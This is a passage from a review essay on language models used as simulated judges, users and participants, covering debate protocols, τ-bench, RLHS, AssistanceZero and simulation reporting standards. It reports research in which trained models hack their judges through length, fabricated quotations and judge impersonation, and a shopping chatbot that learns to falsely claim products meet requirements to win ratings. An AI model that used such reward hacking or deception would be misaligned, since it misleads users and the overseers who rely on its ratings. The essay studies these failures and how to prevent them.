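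But the critic also learned to hack the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every exchange, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also stops the critic from fully explaining a subtle error. When they weakened the judge, the critic often made up quotations and attributed them to the solution. In a similar experiment on easier problems, Wells and colleagues (2026) also found that accuracy rose while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

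It is unclear how much of this applies to human judges. A person would probably not be taken in by a solution that announces that the judge is convinced, but might well be impressed by length or a confident tone. Training against a model finds whatever weaknesses that model has, and a tactic that works only on people would earn no reward and so never appear. The judges in these experiments also never learn, whereas people who judge many debates may learn to recognise common tricks. In the image-based experiments of *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, debate held up better than consultancy against a fixed judge as the agents grew more capable, but the two were about equally effective once the judges were trained too.

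*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) looked for such weaknesses in people. Liu and colleagues had language models write debates about who was guilty in four detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches to use a rhetorical tactic (jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or anchoring). The rewritten side sometimes accused the true culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. They screened the rewritten debates with six language models and kept a debate only if the tactic persuaded at least one model and dissuaded none.

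They then asked 369 people to judge one debate each. Using the tactics raised a side's win rate by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to establish the effect of any single tactic.

People were also right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, which would make it the opposite of the advantage second speakers had with the model judge. But the truthful side spoke first in the same two stories every time, and those stories may have been easier.

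### Juries

*Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and proposes juries as a possible remedy. In a recursive debate, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras describe it in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, the debaters break a complex problem into simpler ones that a judge can assess. This makes rare errors more dangerous. If a judge is right about 95% of simple claims, a dishonest debater may be able to steer the argument towards one of the other 5%, so average accuracy on randomly chosen claims is a poor measure of the risk.

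A jury helps if its members have different blind spots. Suppose each of three judges is wrong about 10% of claims. If they are all wrong about the same claims, their majority verdict is also wrong about 10%, but if their errors are independent, it is wrong about only 2.8%. A debater could still look for claims that the majority gets wrong, but there would be far fewer of them.

Language models often share blind spots. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well ten juries of three models judged whether answers were correct. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the top judges made most of the same mistakes. If three judges with that accuracy made independent mistakes, their jury would be right about 97% of the time.

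People's errors seem to overlap less. When Carro and colleagues combined their human participants' verdicts by majority vote, group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's stated confidence gave 65.3%. Confidence was informative, since individual verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time. Talking the case over did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people deliberated and 62.2% afterwards. People who deliberated with two language models, each arguing for one of the statements, improved by about three points, which could be due to chance.

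Deliberation made more difference to panels of language models, improving the accuracy of some and reducing that of others. When all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, they tended to give in to the majority. A lone dissenter with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, whereas one with the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. Forcing a panel to agree reduced its accuracy from 49% to 44%. In panels of seven that mixed models and personas, deliberation raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The researchers varied models and personas together, so either could explain the improvement.

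The main proposal remains largely untested. Carro and colleagues did not try voting by diverse panels of models, and their debaters argued for assigned statements rather than searching for claims that the jury would get wrong. A proper test would train debaters against a diverse jury and measure whether they found errors that its members shared.

### What to screen with models and what to test on people

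Simulated judges are well suited to finding faults in a procedure, such as a critic winning by writing at length, a debater impersonating the judge, or the verdict changing when the speakers are swapped. A researcher can fix these faults before paying any participants. Models can also help find tactics worth testing on people, as Liu and colleagues' study shows. However, the study cannot show how many tactics the models missed, because people never saw the debates that the models rejected. Showing people a random sample of those debates would provide an estimate.

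A simulated judge is less reliable for choosing between procedures. A researcher who had tested Carro and colleagues' procedures only on Claude Sonnet 4 would have dropped debate, which seems to have helped people. Testing only on diverse panels of seven models would have led the researcher to recommend deliberation, which did not help them. Confidence-weighted voting was the best way to combine verdicts for both models and people, although its lead among the models was small. Screening procedures with several different models, and dropping only those that fail with all of them, would reduce the risk of losing a good one.

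Researchers need human judges to test claims about people, such as whether a procedure makes people more accurate and by how much, whether it works for people with strong beliefs, and which tactics mislead them. Such tests are affordable. A researcher would need nearly 500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between 58% accuracy after debate and 49% after consultancy. At the $4.50 that Liu and colleagues paid each participant, two groups would cost about $4,500 before bonuses and fees.

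In training, by contrast, people cannot judge every answer a system produces. A developer could follow Kim's design for ratings and have people judge a random sample of the debates that the model judges. If the model's verdicts drifted from people's, or from the truth where it was known, the debaters might be learning to exploit the model. The sample would have to include debates from late in training, because debaters will not have learned their best tricks early on.

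## Simulated users in testing and training AI systems

A developer cannot test a conversational assistant with a fixed list of messages, because what a user says next depends on what the assistant has just said. To avoid hiring people for every conversation, developers often have a language model play the user.

τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service agents, works this way. An agent here is a language model that can act as well as talk, for example by looking up an order or cancelling a flight. For each of 165 retail and airline tasks, the simulated user receives a goal and some details, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. It writes an opening message, and the conversation continues until it decides to stop. Meanwhile the agent consults and changes the company's records, and has to follow the company's policies. A program then compares the final records with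 the correct ones and checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task required. The agent's score is the share of tasks it passes. In some tests the simulated user also rates the conversation.

The simulated user does not calculate the score, but its behaviour determines how hard the agent's job is. Suppose two agents do better when customers give all their details at once than when customers leave some out. Half of real customers give everything at once, but 90% of simulated ones do:

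| | Details given at once | Details left out | Score with real customers | Score with simulated customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 50% | 65% | 77% |
| Agent B | 75% | 65% | 70% | 74% |

The simulation overstates both agents' scores, but it overstates the worse agent's score more, so a developer who relied on it would choose the wrong agent. Simulated users' ratings can add a second error if those users like conversations that people would find tiresome.

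### Easier customers than people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured these errors by comparing simulated users with people. They recruited 451 people to play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks, three per task, and then gave the same roles to 31 language models. The agent ran on GPT-5.2 throughout.

They summarise each model's fidelity in an index from 0 to 100, which averages six scores. Four of them compare how people and simulated users talk. For each feature of the conversation,

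score = 100 × 2 × (smaller value) / (simulated value + human value)

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48. The fifth score compares how often the agent succeeded on tasks of similar difficulty, and the sixth compares users' ratings. The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. People scored 92.7 when Zhou and colleagues compared separate groups of them with one another:

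| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information given per message | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Seeking clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reacting to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Agent's success | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Style accounts for more than 40% of the gap in the index, while the agent's success accounts for very little. A developer who only wants to know how often an agent completes its tasks may therefore find DeepSeek-V3.1 more useful than its overall score suggests. The index also compares averages, so a model could do well on the conversational measures even if all its simulated users behaved alike.

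Other models distorted the agent's success rate more. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people but up to 77.8% with simulated users, and its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models than with people. Zhou and colleagues think simulated users create an "easy mode" by volunteering information and staying patient. A simulated customer might open with a full name, an email address and an order number, while a person just asks for help with a return. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People also complained when the agent got something wrong, while simulated users tended to suggest another approach.

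Simulated users also rated the agent more generously than people did. When GPT-5.1 and people rated the same conversations, GPT-5.1 scored the agent's human-likeness higher by 55% of the rating scale and its overall quality higher by 18%, but it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

The benchmark's automatic check is not a good substitute for users' ratings either. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, but only about 67% of those that passed. The users are probably wrong in some of these cases, since they cannot see the company's records and may believe an agent that wrongly says it has made a change. But the check also fails an agent that solves the customer's problem in an unexpected way.

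### Who the simulated user resembles

A single simulated user cannot represent everyone. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria played the customers in 18 of the retail tasks, with an agent that ran on GPT-4o.

The researchers first measured how much the choice of simulated user affects an agent's success rate, using all 115 retail tasks. The same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could report an improvement of almost nine percentage points without changing the agent. The newest models may be better at playing the customer, or their training data may have included the benchmark.

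For the comparison with people, Seshadri and colleagues ran every retail task five times with a simulated user and sorted the tasks by how many runs the agent passed. They then chose three tasks from each of the six levels, from no passes to five. The simulation's error is the average gap, across these levels, between the agent's success with simulated users and with people. These are the results for participants aged 18 to 34:

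| Group | Agent's success with people | Simulation's error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

With about 40 people in each group, chance would produce an error of several points, so the exact ranking of the countries is unreliable. The evidence for a difference between American dialects is stronger. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was almost 19 points, though that group included only 22 speakers of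 African American Vernacular English.

An accurate average can hide large errors. The six levels run from 0% to 100%, so the agent's average success rate with simulated users was 50% by design, which almost exactly matches its rate with speakers of Standard American English. But at a typical level, the simulation was still off by 11.7 points for this group. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of American participants on tasks it had never passed with a simulated user, and with 39.0% on tasks it had passed three times out of five.

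The way the researchers sorted the tasks probably explains part of this pattern. If an agent passes a task 20% of the time, it has a 33% chance of failing five runs in a row, which would put the task in the hardest level. New runs with the same simulated user would then look better than the first five. But the sorting cannot explain the difference between dialects, because all the groups drew from the same 18 tasks.

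Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. With simulated users, they blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures and the user alone for 40%. With people, they blamed the agent for 24% and the user for 62%. A developer who studied only simulated conversations would work on the agent's execution and might miss its trouble with customers who are vague or misunderstand it.

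This result also raises a doubt about both studies. The participants were playing customers whose goals somebody else had written. If they forgot part of the instructions, the agent failed the task, whereas real customers are less likely to forget what they came for. Some of the gap between people and simulated users may therefore exist because simulated users are better at following a script.

### Models trained to talk as users

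Records of real conversations avoid this problem, because the users had their own goals. For *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 conversations between people and chatbots on 16 subjects, including health, travel and job applications. They summarised what each person wanted and had seven kinds of simulated user pursue the same goals with a chatbot.

The simulated users were again easier to deal with than real users. They gave more positive feedback, expressed joy more often and disclosed more about themselves. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when told to act as a human user. Giving it a persona suited to the task, such as an adult who has just learned they have diabetes, raised this to 2,102 words. The personal details it disclosed also became less like those of real users, because the model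 mentioned details supplied by the persona prompt.

Unlike the other six, UserLM was trained on real users' messages, by Naous and colleagues. It came closest to real users on most measures. About 7% of UserLM's feedback would have to change to match the kinds that real users gave, compared with 25% to 45% for the models that relied on prompts. But some of the test conversations came from the same collection as UserLM's training data. Liu and colleagues also followed its developers' advice to reject messages shorter than 3 words or longer than 25, which partly explains why its messages were short. UserLM also missed differences between subjects. For example, real users expressed sadness more often when writing songs and poems than when thinking of brand names.

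UserLM did much worse in Zhou and colleagues' customer service tasks, where its index was 62.0. It sometimes left its user role and introduced itself as the customer service agent. The tested version of HumanLM, a 2026 model whose developers tried to match users' underlying states as well as their replies, scored 46.9. Agents succeeded less often with these specialised models than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty in following detailed instructions, not to greater realism. A simulated user has to sound like a person and pursue an assigned goal, and training on ordinary chats seems to help mainly with sounding like a person.

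Changing the prompt has had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona prompt for GPT-5-mini based on their findings about people's behaviour. On 50 tasks, some features of the model's behaviour moved closer to people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues had more success with a narrower instruction to be less polite, which reduced the simulation's error for some of the groups it represented worst.

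### Testing for social harms

Developers also use simulated users to look for harms that may emerge only as a conversation develops. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) tested for behaviour that might encourage people to see an AI system as human, such as claiming to have feelings or a childhood. A simulated user held 960 five-exchange conversations with each of four systems. Three language models labelled the replies for 13 kinds of behaviour, and the researchers counted first-person pronouns as a fourteenth.

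All four systems behaved similarly. They often used the first person and validated the user's feelings, and they were most humanlike in conversations about friendship and life coaching. Nine of the 14 behaviours first appeared after the opening exchange in at least half of the conversations where they occurred, so a test with single questions would have missed much of this behaviour.

Ibrahim and colleagues then checked their results with 1,101 people. They prompted one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to show either many or few of the behaviours, and each participant talked to one version for 10 to 20 minutes. On average, participants rated the human-likeness of the version with many behaviours at 4 out of 5, and the other at 3.25. They also used more human terms to describe the version with many behaviours in their own words. The automated test and the human study therefore gave the same result about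 which version would seem more human.

This supports the choice of behaviours to measure, but is weaker evidence for the simulated user. The study did not test whether real people draw out the same behaviours at the same rate as the simulated user. Crowdworkers found the simulated user convincing and rated its messages as more humanlike than the systems' replies. But a simulated user can seem human in each conversation and still be more open or agreeable than most people. The two versions of Gemini also differed much more than the four systems did, so the test may not be able to rank systems that behave alike.

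The agreeableness of simulated users would matter more in a test for sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Such a test needs users who dispute correct answers or hold on to mistaken beliefs. If simulated users seldom object, the assistant has few chances to give in and could seem less sycophantic than it is. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest adapting their method to vulnerable users, for instance to study whether a system reinforces delusions. Simulation is attractive here because it would be wrong to expose such people to a harmful system, but for the same reason researchers have little human data to check the simulations against.

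### Training on simulated ratings

A simulated user that rates conversations can also supply the feedback for training. In 2023, Dubois and colleagues introduced AlpacaFarm, a framework that simulates human feedback so that researchers can study training methods without recruiting raters. Lee and colleagues later found that training on a language model's feedback gave results similar to those of RLHF. But RLHF is a weak standard of comparison if people's own ratings are misleading.

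Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied a chatbot that advises shoppers. The shopper chooses between three products and has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. Only the chatbot can see the products' features. A larger language model played the shopper. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy and picked the shop that had served it better. The researchers trained the chatbot on thousands of these comparisons.

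They measured the real worth of each decision separately. Buying nothing is worth 0, and buying a product that does not meet the requirement is worth −1. Otherwise,

worth = lowest price of any suitable product / price paid

If two televisions have 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one is worth 1 and buying the other is worth 0.77.

As training went on, the simulated shoppers became more satisfied, but the value of their decisions fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that products met the requirement when they did not, and it received its reward as soon as the conversation ended, before the shopper could find out.

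Liang and colleagues corrected this by delaying the rating. The simulated shopper makes a decision, learns whether the product meets the requirement and only then rates the chatbot. The chatbot's claims cannot change what the shopper learns, so a false claim no longer improves the rating. With this change, satisfaction and worth rose together. The method can work even if the simulated outcome is not perfectly accurate, as long as the chatbot cannot influence it.

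Two hundred people tried the resulting chatbots, half with each version. They rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase was suitable, and could then return it, which the researchers counted as regret:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
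| Average worth of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's first ratings did not distinguish the honest chatbot from the deceptive one. The simulated shopper was also misled, because it simulated people well in this respect. When 30 people judged each of ten pairs of conversations, the majority preferred the same shop as the simulated shopper every time. Ten pairs are too few to establish perfect agreement, since a simulation that matched people 80% of the time would get all ten right about 11% of the time. But a more faithful simulation would not have solved the problem, because people make the same mistake.

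The delayed rating works well here because the shopper soon finds out whether a product has 8K resolution. Advice about a career or an illness may take years to prove right or wrong, in which case a simulated outcome would be a guess. Shoppers in the human study who didn't buy anything also got no new information, so they had no reason to lower their rating of a chatbot that wrongly told them no product was suitable.

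### Training with a simulated partner

Another approach does not reward the assistant for ratings at all. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant work towards the same goal, but only the person knows what it is. The assistant learns to maximise

expected value of Σ γᵗ R(situation, person's action, assistant's action; goal)

where R is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Deceiving the person earns nothing, because the reward depends on the goal and not on what the person thinks has happened. The assistant also has a reason to find out what the person wants.

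To infer a person's goal from their actions, an AI assistant needs a model of how people behave. Suppose an assistant is helping someone build a house and thinks they are equally likely to want a wall three or four blocks high. The person then removes a block from the fourth row. If the assistant's model assumes that people do this 20% of the time when they want three blocks, and 1% of the time by accident when they want four, the assistant will be 95% sure that the person wants three. If people actually slip 10% of the time, it should be only 67% sure, so the misspecified model makes it overconfident about the person's goal.

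Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, applied this approach to building houses in a version of the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Training takes far more games than people could play, so the assistant practised with a simulated partner. The researchers compared eight candidates for the role. They measured how badly each predicted people's actions, using the same kind of score as Binz and colleagues used for Centaur, and how quickly each built a house alone. These are three of them:

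| Simulated partner | Prediction error | House complete after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Plans how to reach the goal | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates people | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates people and plans | 1.98 | 75% |
| People | | 80% |

The partner that only planned was too efficient to resemble a person. The partner that only imitated people predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated when it acted alone, much as Centaur's did in some of the tests by Namazova and colleagues. The partner that combined both methods predicted actions almost as accurately and worked at close to human speed, so Laidlaw and colleagues used it for the final assistant.

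Sixteen people then built a house alone and with three helpers. They needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than without help. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper and 4.0 for an experienced human player. Participants were impressed that the new assistant learned from corrections, so that if they removed one misplaced block, it would remove others like it.

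The simulated partner had learned from only 18 games played by five people, so it is encouraging that the assistant could help 16 others. But Minecraft houses make the problem easier, because the researchers choose the goal during training and a program can count the correct blocks. The study did not compare the assistant with one trained by RLHF, which would have been hard to apply to the game. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that AssistanceZero performs well in practice, but researchers still lacked algorithms that provably learn the best way to play assistance games.

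Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way, with one language model playing a user who has a task and another judging whether the chatbot completed it. The chatbot would gain nothing by fooling the user, but it might learn to fool the judge instead.

### Optimising against a model of people

Errors in a simulated user distort the score when a developer tests a finished system, but during training they can also affect what the system learns, as judge hacking shows. Williams and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models can learn manipulative behaviour from simulated users' feedback. Laidlaw and colleagues cite this work as evidence that RLHF can reward an assistant for fooling people into approving of unhelpful actions.

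Even a reward based on the true goal can go wrong if the developer defines it carelessly. In one experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded an assistant only for the blocks it placed or removed itself. They warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might benefit from stopping the person from building and doing the work itself.

In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant argued for building AI systems without detailed models of people. The shopping experiment gives one reason to consider this. People's first impressions, normally an independent check on a chatbot, could not expose this one's faults because it had trained against a simulation that shared their weakness. The better a simulation predicts people's approval, the less their approval can reveal about a system trained on it. When a program can verify the result, a developer can avoid this problem by training without a simulated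 person.

An assistant that has to work out what someone wants cannot easily do without a model of people. Laidlaw and colleagues consider an accurate model essential, since an assistant that misreads people will help them badly. Even without an explicit model, interpreting human ratings requires assumptions about people. A language model also learns a great deal about how people respond from the text it is trained to predict, whether or not its developer wants it to.

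The two training experiments suggest a narrower rule, that the model of a person should supply behaviour but not the final verdict. In the Minecraft game, the simulated partner acts and the goal determines the reward. In the shopping experiment, the simulated shopper still gives the rating, but only after seeing facts that the chatbot cannot alter. Neither safeguard ensures that the simulated behaviour is realistic. Laidlaw and colleagues looked for that problem by testing each assistant with the seven simulated partners it had not trained with. This can reveal an assistant that has adapted to the quirks of one partner, but not an error that all eight share, so the researchers still needed the 16 people.

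## Standards for designing and reporting simulation studies

A simulation's results depend on the model, the temperature and the prompt, so a researcher who sees the results before fixing these settings can keep changing them until the results support a hypothesis. Social scientists call this freedom analytic flexibility, and they know from studies with human participants that it produces false positives when researchers do not disclose it. Simulation makes the problem worse because a new set of simulated participants costs little and takes minutes to generate.

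### How far the choices can move a result

*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data* (Cummins, 2025) measured the effect of such choices on two questionnaires that 85 people had completed. One measured belief in a just world, the idea that people generally get what they deserve. The other compared people's gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans. Cummins simulated the same 85 people with nine language models in 252 configurations, which varied the temperature or amount of reasoning, the demographic facts in the prompt, and whether the model answered the questions together or separately.

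Real people's scores on the two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.26. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, so a researcher could have reported a strong positive relationship, a moderate negative one or none. One configuration of GPT-3.5 gave 0.24, close to the human result. Raising its temperature from 1 to 1.5 changed the correlation to −0.18, and lowering it to 0.5 changed it to 0.00.

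Chance explains only part of this spread. With 85 participants, it would usually move a correlation by less than about 0.2, and the same range appeared among configurations with a temperature of 0, where a model's answers hardly vary from run to run. But the human correlation is uncertain too. When Cummins repeatedly split the real participants in half, one half predicted the other's correlation with a median error of 0.24, close to the 0.26 for a typical configuration. The study is therefore stronger evidence that results depend on the configuration than that a typical configuration is far from the true human correlation.

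The second test repeated a well-known study in which Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3 to predict Americans' survey answers from their other answers. They measured how strongly each pair of answers was associated in the simulated data and in the human data, and found a correlation of 0.72 between the two sets of associations. Cummins repeated the analysis with 500 of the respondents and 66 configurations. Thirteen configurations did not produce enough usable answers, because some models refused to guess a person's age, gender or race. The other 53 gave correlations from 0.23 to 0.84. The settings that did best here had done worse than about 73% of configurations in the first study, so success on one task did not reliably predict success on the other.

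Choosing the configuration that best matches some human data helps only if there are enough data. Cummins chose the best configuration using half of the human participants and tested it on the other half. In the first study, the chosen configuration gave a correlation of 0.169 in the first half, almost exactly the human value of 0.165, but −0.02 in the second half, where the human value was 0.357. In the second study, where each half had 250 people, the match declined only from 0.877 to 0.804. With about 40 people, the best of 252 configurations may well have matched by luck.

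Cummins therefore wants researchers to register in advance what the simulation is for, which human data they will test it against and what will count as a good match. They should choose a configuration using one part of the human data and test it on another. They should also report the results of all plausible configurations, for example as a specification curve, which plots the results in order of size.

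### Rules against other errors

Registration stops a researcher from picking the result, but an honest researcher can still register a configuration whose result depends on an arbitrary formatting choice. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing for this with a robustness audit, in which the researcher varies the design of the simulation and checks whether the conclusion still holds.

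An experiment with the Prisoner's Dilemma shows why researchers need to audit the effect of prompt format. In this game, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played ten rounds, each with a persona prompt describing a strategic player who wants the highest payoff. Writing the persona as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph reduced cooperation by 76 percentage points. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. A researcher who audited only the DeepSeek model would have concluded that the format did not matter.

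Some changes to a simulation should change its results. In a simulated social network, Ye and colleagues found that the share of interactions between like-minded agents rose from 46% to 54% when the starting network had slightly more links between such agents. A real network might respond in the same way, so this sensitivity limits the conditions under which a claim holds but doesn't discredit it. In their audit form, Ye and colleagues ask researchers to separate changes in the social situation from changes in how the prompt describes it.

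A stable result can still misrepresent how people behave. Most advanced models asked for 19 or 20 in the money request game, so an audit might find their behaviour stable even though the students behaved differently.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) deals with simulated societies, where many agents interact. Its 2026 version includes an audit of 576 studies from 350 papers, which tested them against six principles:

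| Principle | What it requires | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have varied backgrounds | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to statistics from the researcher | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update what they have learned | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt does not tell agents to behave as the researcher expects | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | The model cannot tell what the experiment is testing | 37.7% |
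| Realism | The researcher compares results with human data, not just with a theory | 36.1% |

The percentages leave out studies that reported too little to be judged. Only 14 of the 576 met all six principles, and 91.1% clearly broke at least one.

These counts depend partly on language models' judgements of minimal control and unawareness. On a sample of 33 simulations, the models' judgements of minimal control agreed only moderately with a human's. The models often misclassified ordinary personality descriptions as steering, so the true rate of compliance may be higher. A study failed on unawareness if at least half of six models guessed its aim, but a model can guess the aim without changing its behaviour.

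One of five reproductions in the same work suggests that recognition does change behaviour. The original study tested a theory that groups of three settle into balanced patterns, such as two friends with a shared enemy. When the prompt listed everyone's relationships, 60.7% of groups were balanced. This fell to 34.4% when the researchers made agents infer the relationships from conversation, varied the agents' backgrounds and concealed the theory. Requiring interaction alone made almost no difference.

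In another reproduction, about fake news, the original prompt had told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. Removing this instruction cut the share of agents who believed the false story from 56% to 33%. The instruction therefore produced much of the effect, but the version without it is not necessarily more realistic, since people do have confirmation bias. *The PIMMUR Principles* claims that such collective effects often vanish or reverse under its rules, but the original pattern survived in the reproduction about the growth of social networks.

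Agents with varied backgrounds may still behave alike. In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to state the limits within which a simulation can support a claim, based on how much variation the question requires. Thomas Schelling's model produces segregated neighbourhoods even when everyone follows the same rule, so uniform agents may be adequate for studying how segregation arises, but they would be inadequate for studying how a minority resists a rumour. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 studies and found that most compared their results with real data, but fewer than half measured variation, and most of those found less of it than among people. Where variation is too low, Wu and colleagues would allow claims only about broad patterns in the group.

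Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, accept language models in educational games and, under certain conditions, in exploratory work. To explain why something happens, they require a conventional simulation with explicit rules. The language model must have a limited role in that simulation, and including it must improve on a simpler model without one. They consider precise forecasts unsupported. Ye and colleagues, by contrast, would give some weight to policy claims that survive the most demanding audits, though less than to studies of people.

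The disagreement depends on how much researchers can learn about people from results that are stable across models. Juries of language models often made the same mistakes, so agreement between models is weak evidence until researchers compare the models with human data. For confirmatory research, Hullman and colleagues would use statistical calibration to add such data.

Lin's rules concern what researchers say about their results. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, argues against treating models as replacements for participants, and the published version, *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*, names six mistakes. Each could occur in the survey about trust in health chatbots:

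| Fallacy | How it might appear |
|---|---|
| Equating token prediction with human intelligence | Assuming that a model that writes fluently about illness reasons about it as patients do |
| Treating the model as the average human | Taking its answer without a persona as the typical adult's |
| Interpreting alignment as explanation | Concluding from matching percentages that the model shows why people trust chatbots |
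| Anthropomorphising AI systems | Reporting that the simulated caretaker is afraid of a wrong diagnosis |
| Essentialising identities | Presenting her answer as what 46-year-old women think |
| Substituting model data for human evidence | Reporting that 52% of adults trust chatbots when no adult answered |

The third mistake is the most disputed. *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research* (Flórez Sánchez, 2025) distinguishes researchers who accept a simulation because its answers reliably match people's from those who also want evidence about how the model produces those answers. The same dispute arose over Centaur, whose critics objected that predicting behaviour does not explain it.

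### Who has to follow the rules

These proposals, like reporting checklists, bind nobody until a journal, funder, employer or ethics committee adopts them. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, introduced GUIDE-LLM, a form developed by 80 researchers from psychology, economics, machine learning and other fields. Researchers state what they used each language model for and complete the relevant parts separately for each model. At least one paper from October 2026, *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, includes the form. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) goes further by separating what researchers must report from what they should report, but even the mandatory items are binding only where an institution enforces them.

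A dated registration is needed to show what researchers had chosen before they saw the results, because a completed form records only what they report having done.

Cummins notes that companies such as Toluna, Ipsos and Qualtrics market synthetic participants or panels as supplements to, or replacements for, human participants. A client who sees only the final percentages cannot tell how many configurations the supplier tried. Professional bodies in survey and market research can bind their members through codes of conduct, but not other companies, so clients should ask suppliers directly about their methods.

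### Consent, disclosure and persuasion

Someone who agrees to answer a survey has not agreed to let a digital twin answer other questions in their name. Researchers could ask the twin about subjects the person refused to discuss, and others might mistake its guesses for the person's views. A consent form should say that researchers will build a twin, what they will ask it, which company will process the person's record and how the person can withdraw. If the record is only in a prompt, researchers can simply delete it, but withdrawal is much harder if they have trained a model on it.

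Readers also need to know when participants were simulated. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) recommends documenting the prompts, model versions and checks, and stating clearly when findings come from simulations. That statement should appear next to the result, because a headline or chart may circulate without the methods section.

The same guide advises researchers to check whether a model can credibly represent a group before simulating it. For marginalised or vulnerable groups, it recommends working with members to write the prompts, interpret the answers and decide which uses are acceptable. This consultation has to come early enough for the group to refuse. Without it, researchers could simulate refugees' views on housing, for example, and influence a policy without asking any refugee.

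Accurate simulations can also be misused. A simulation that predicts how people respond to messages can help a health agency find its clearest leaflet, but it can also help a fraudster find the most convincing lie. Either could test thousands of drafts without showing the failed ones to anyone. Publishing the full method would help both. Researchers can limit the harm by publishing their accuracy tests and human data while restricting access to the most effective messages and to any model they have trained to predict responses.

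### A pilot with simulated raters

Suppose a developer's raters often choose wrong answers because the answers sound confident. The developer writes a new instruction telling raters to check the main factual claim before choosing, and tries it on simulated raters first.

Before the pilot, the developer registers the modest claim that the instruction is worth testing on people, along with a fixed set of 200 answer pairs, each with one correct answer. The wrong answer sounds more confident in half the pairs and less confident in the rest, so an instruction that only made raters distrust confidence would reduce errors in the first half and increase them in the second. The outcome is the share of wrong picks, and the developer will proceed to a human trial if the new instruction lowers it in at least three-quarters of the configurations.

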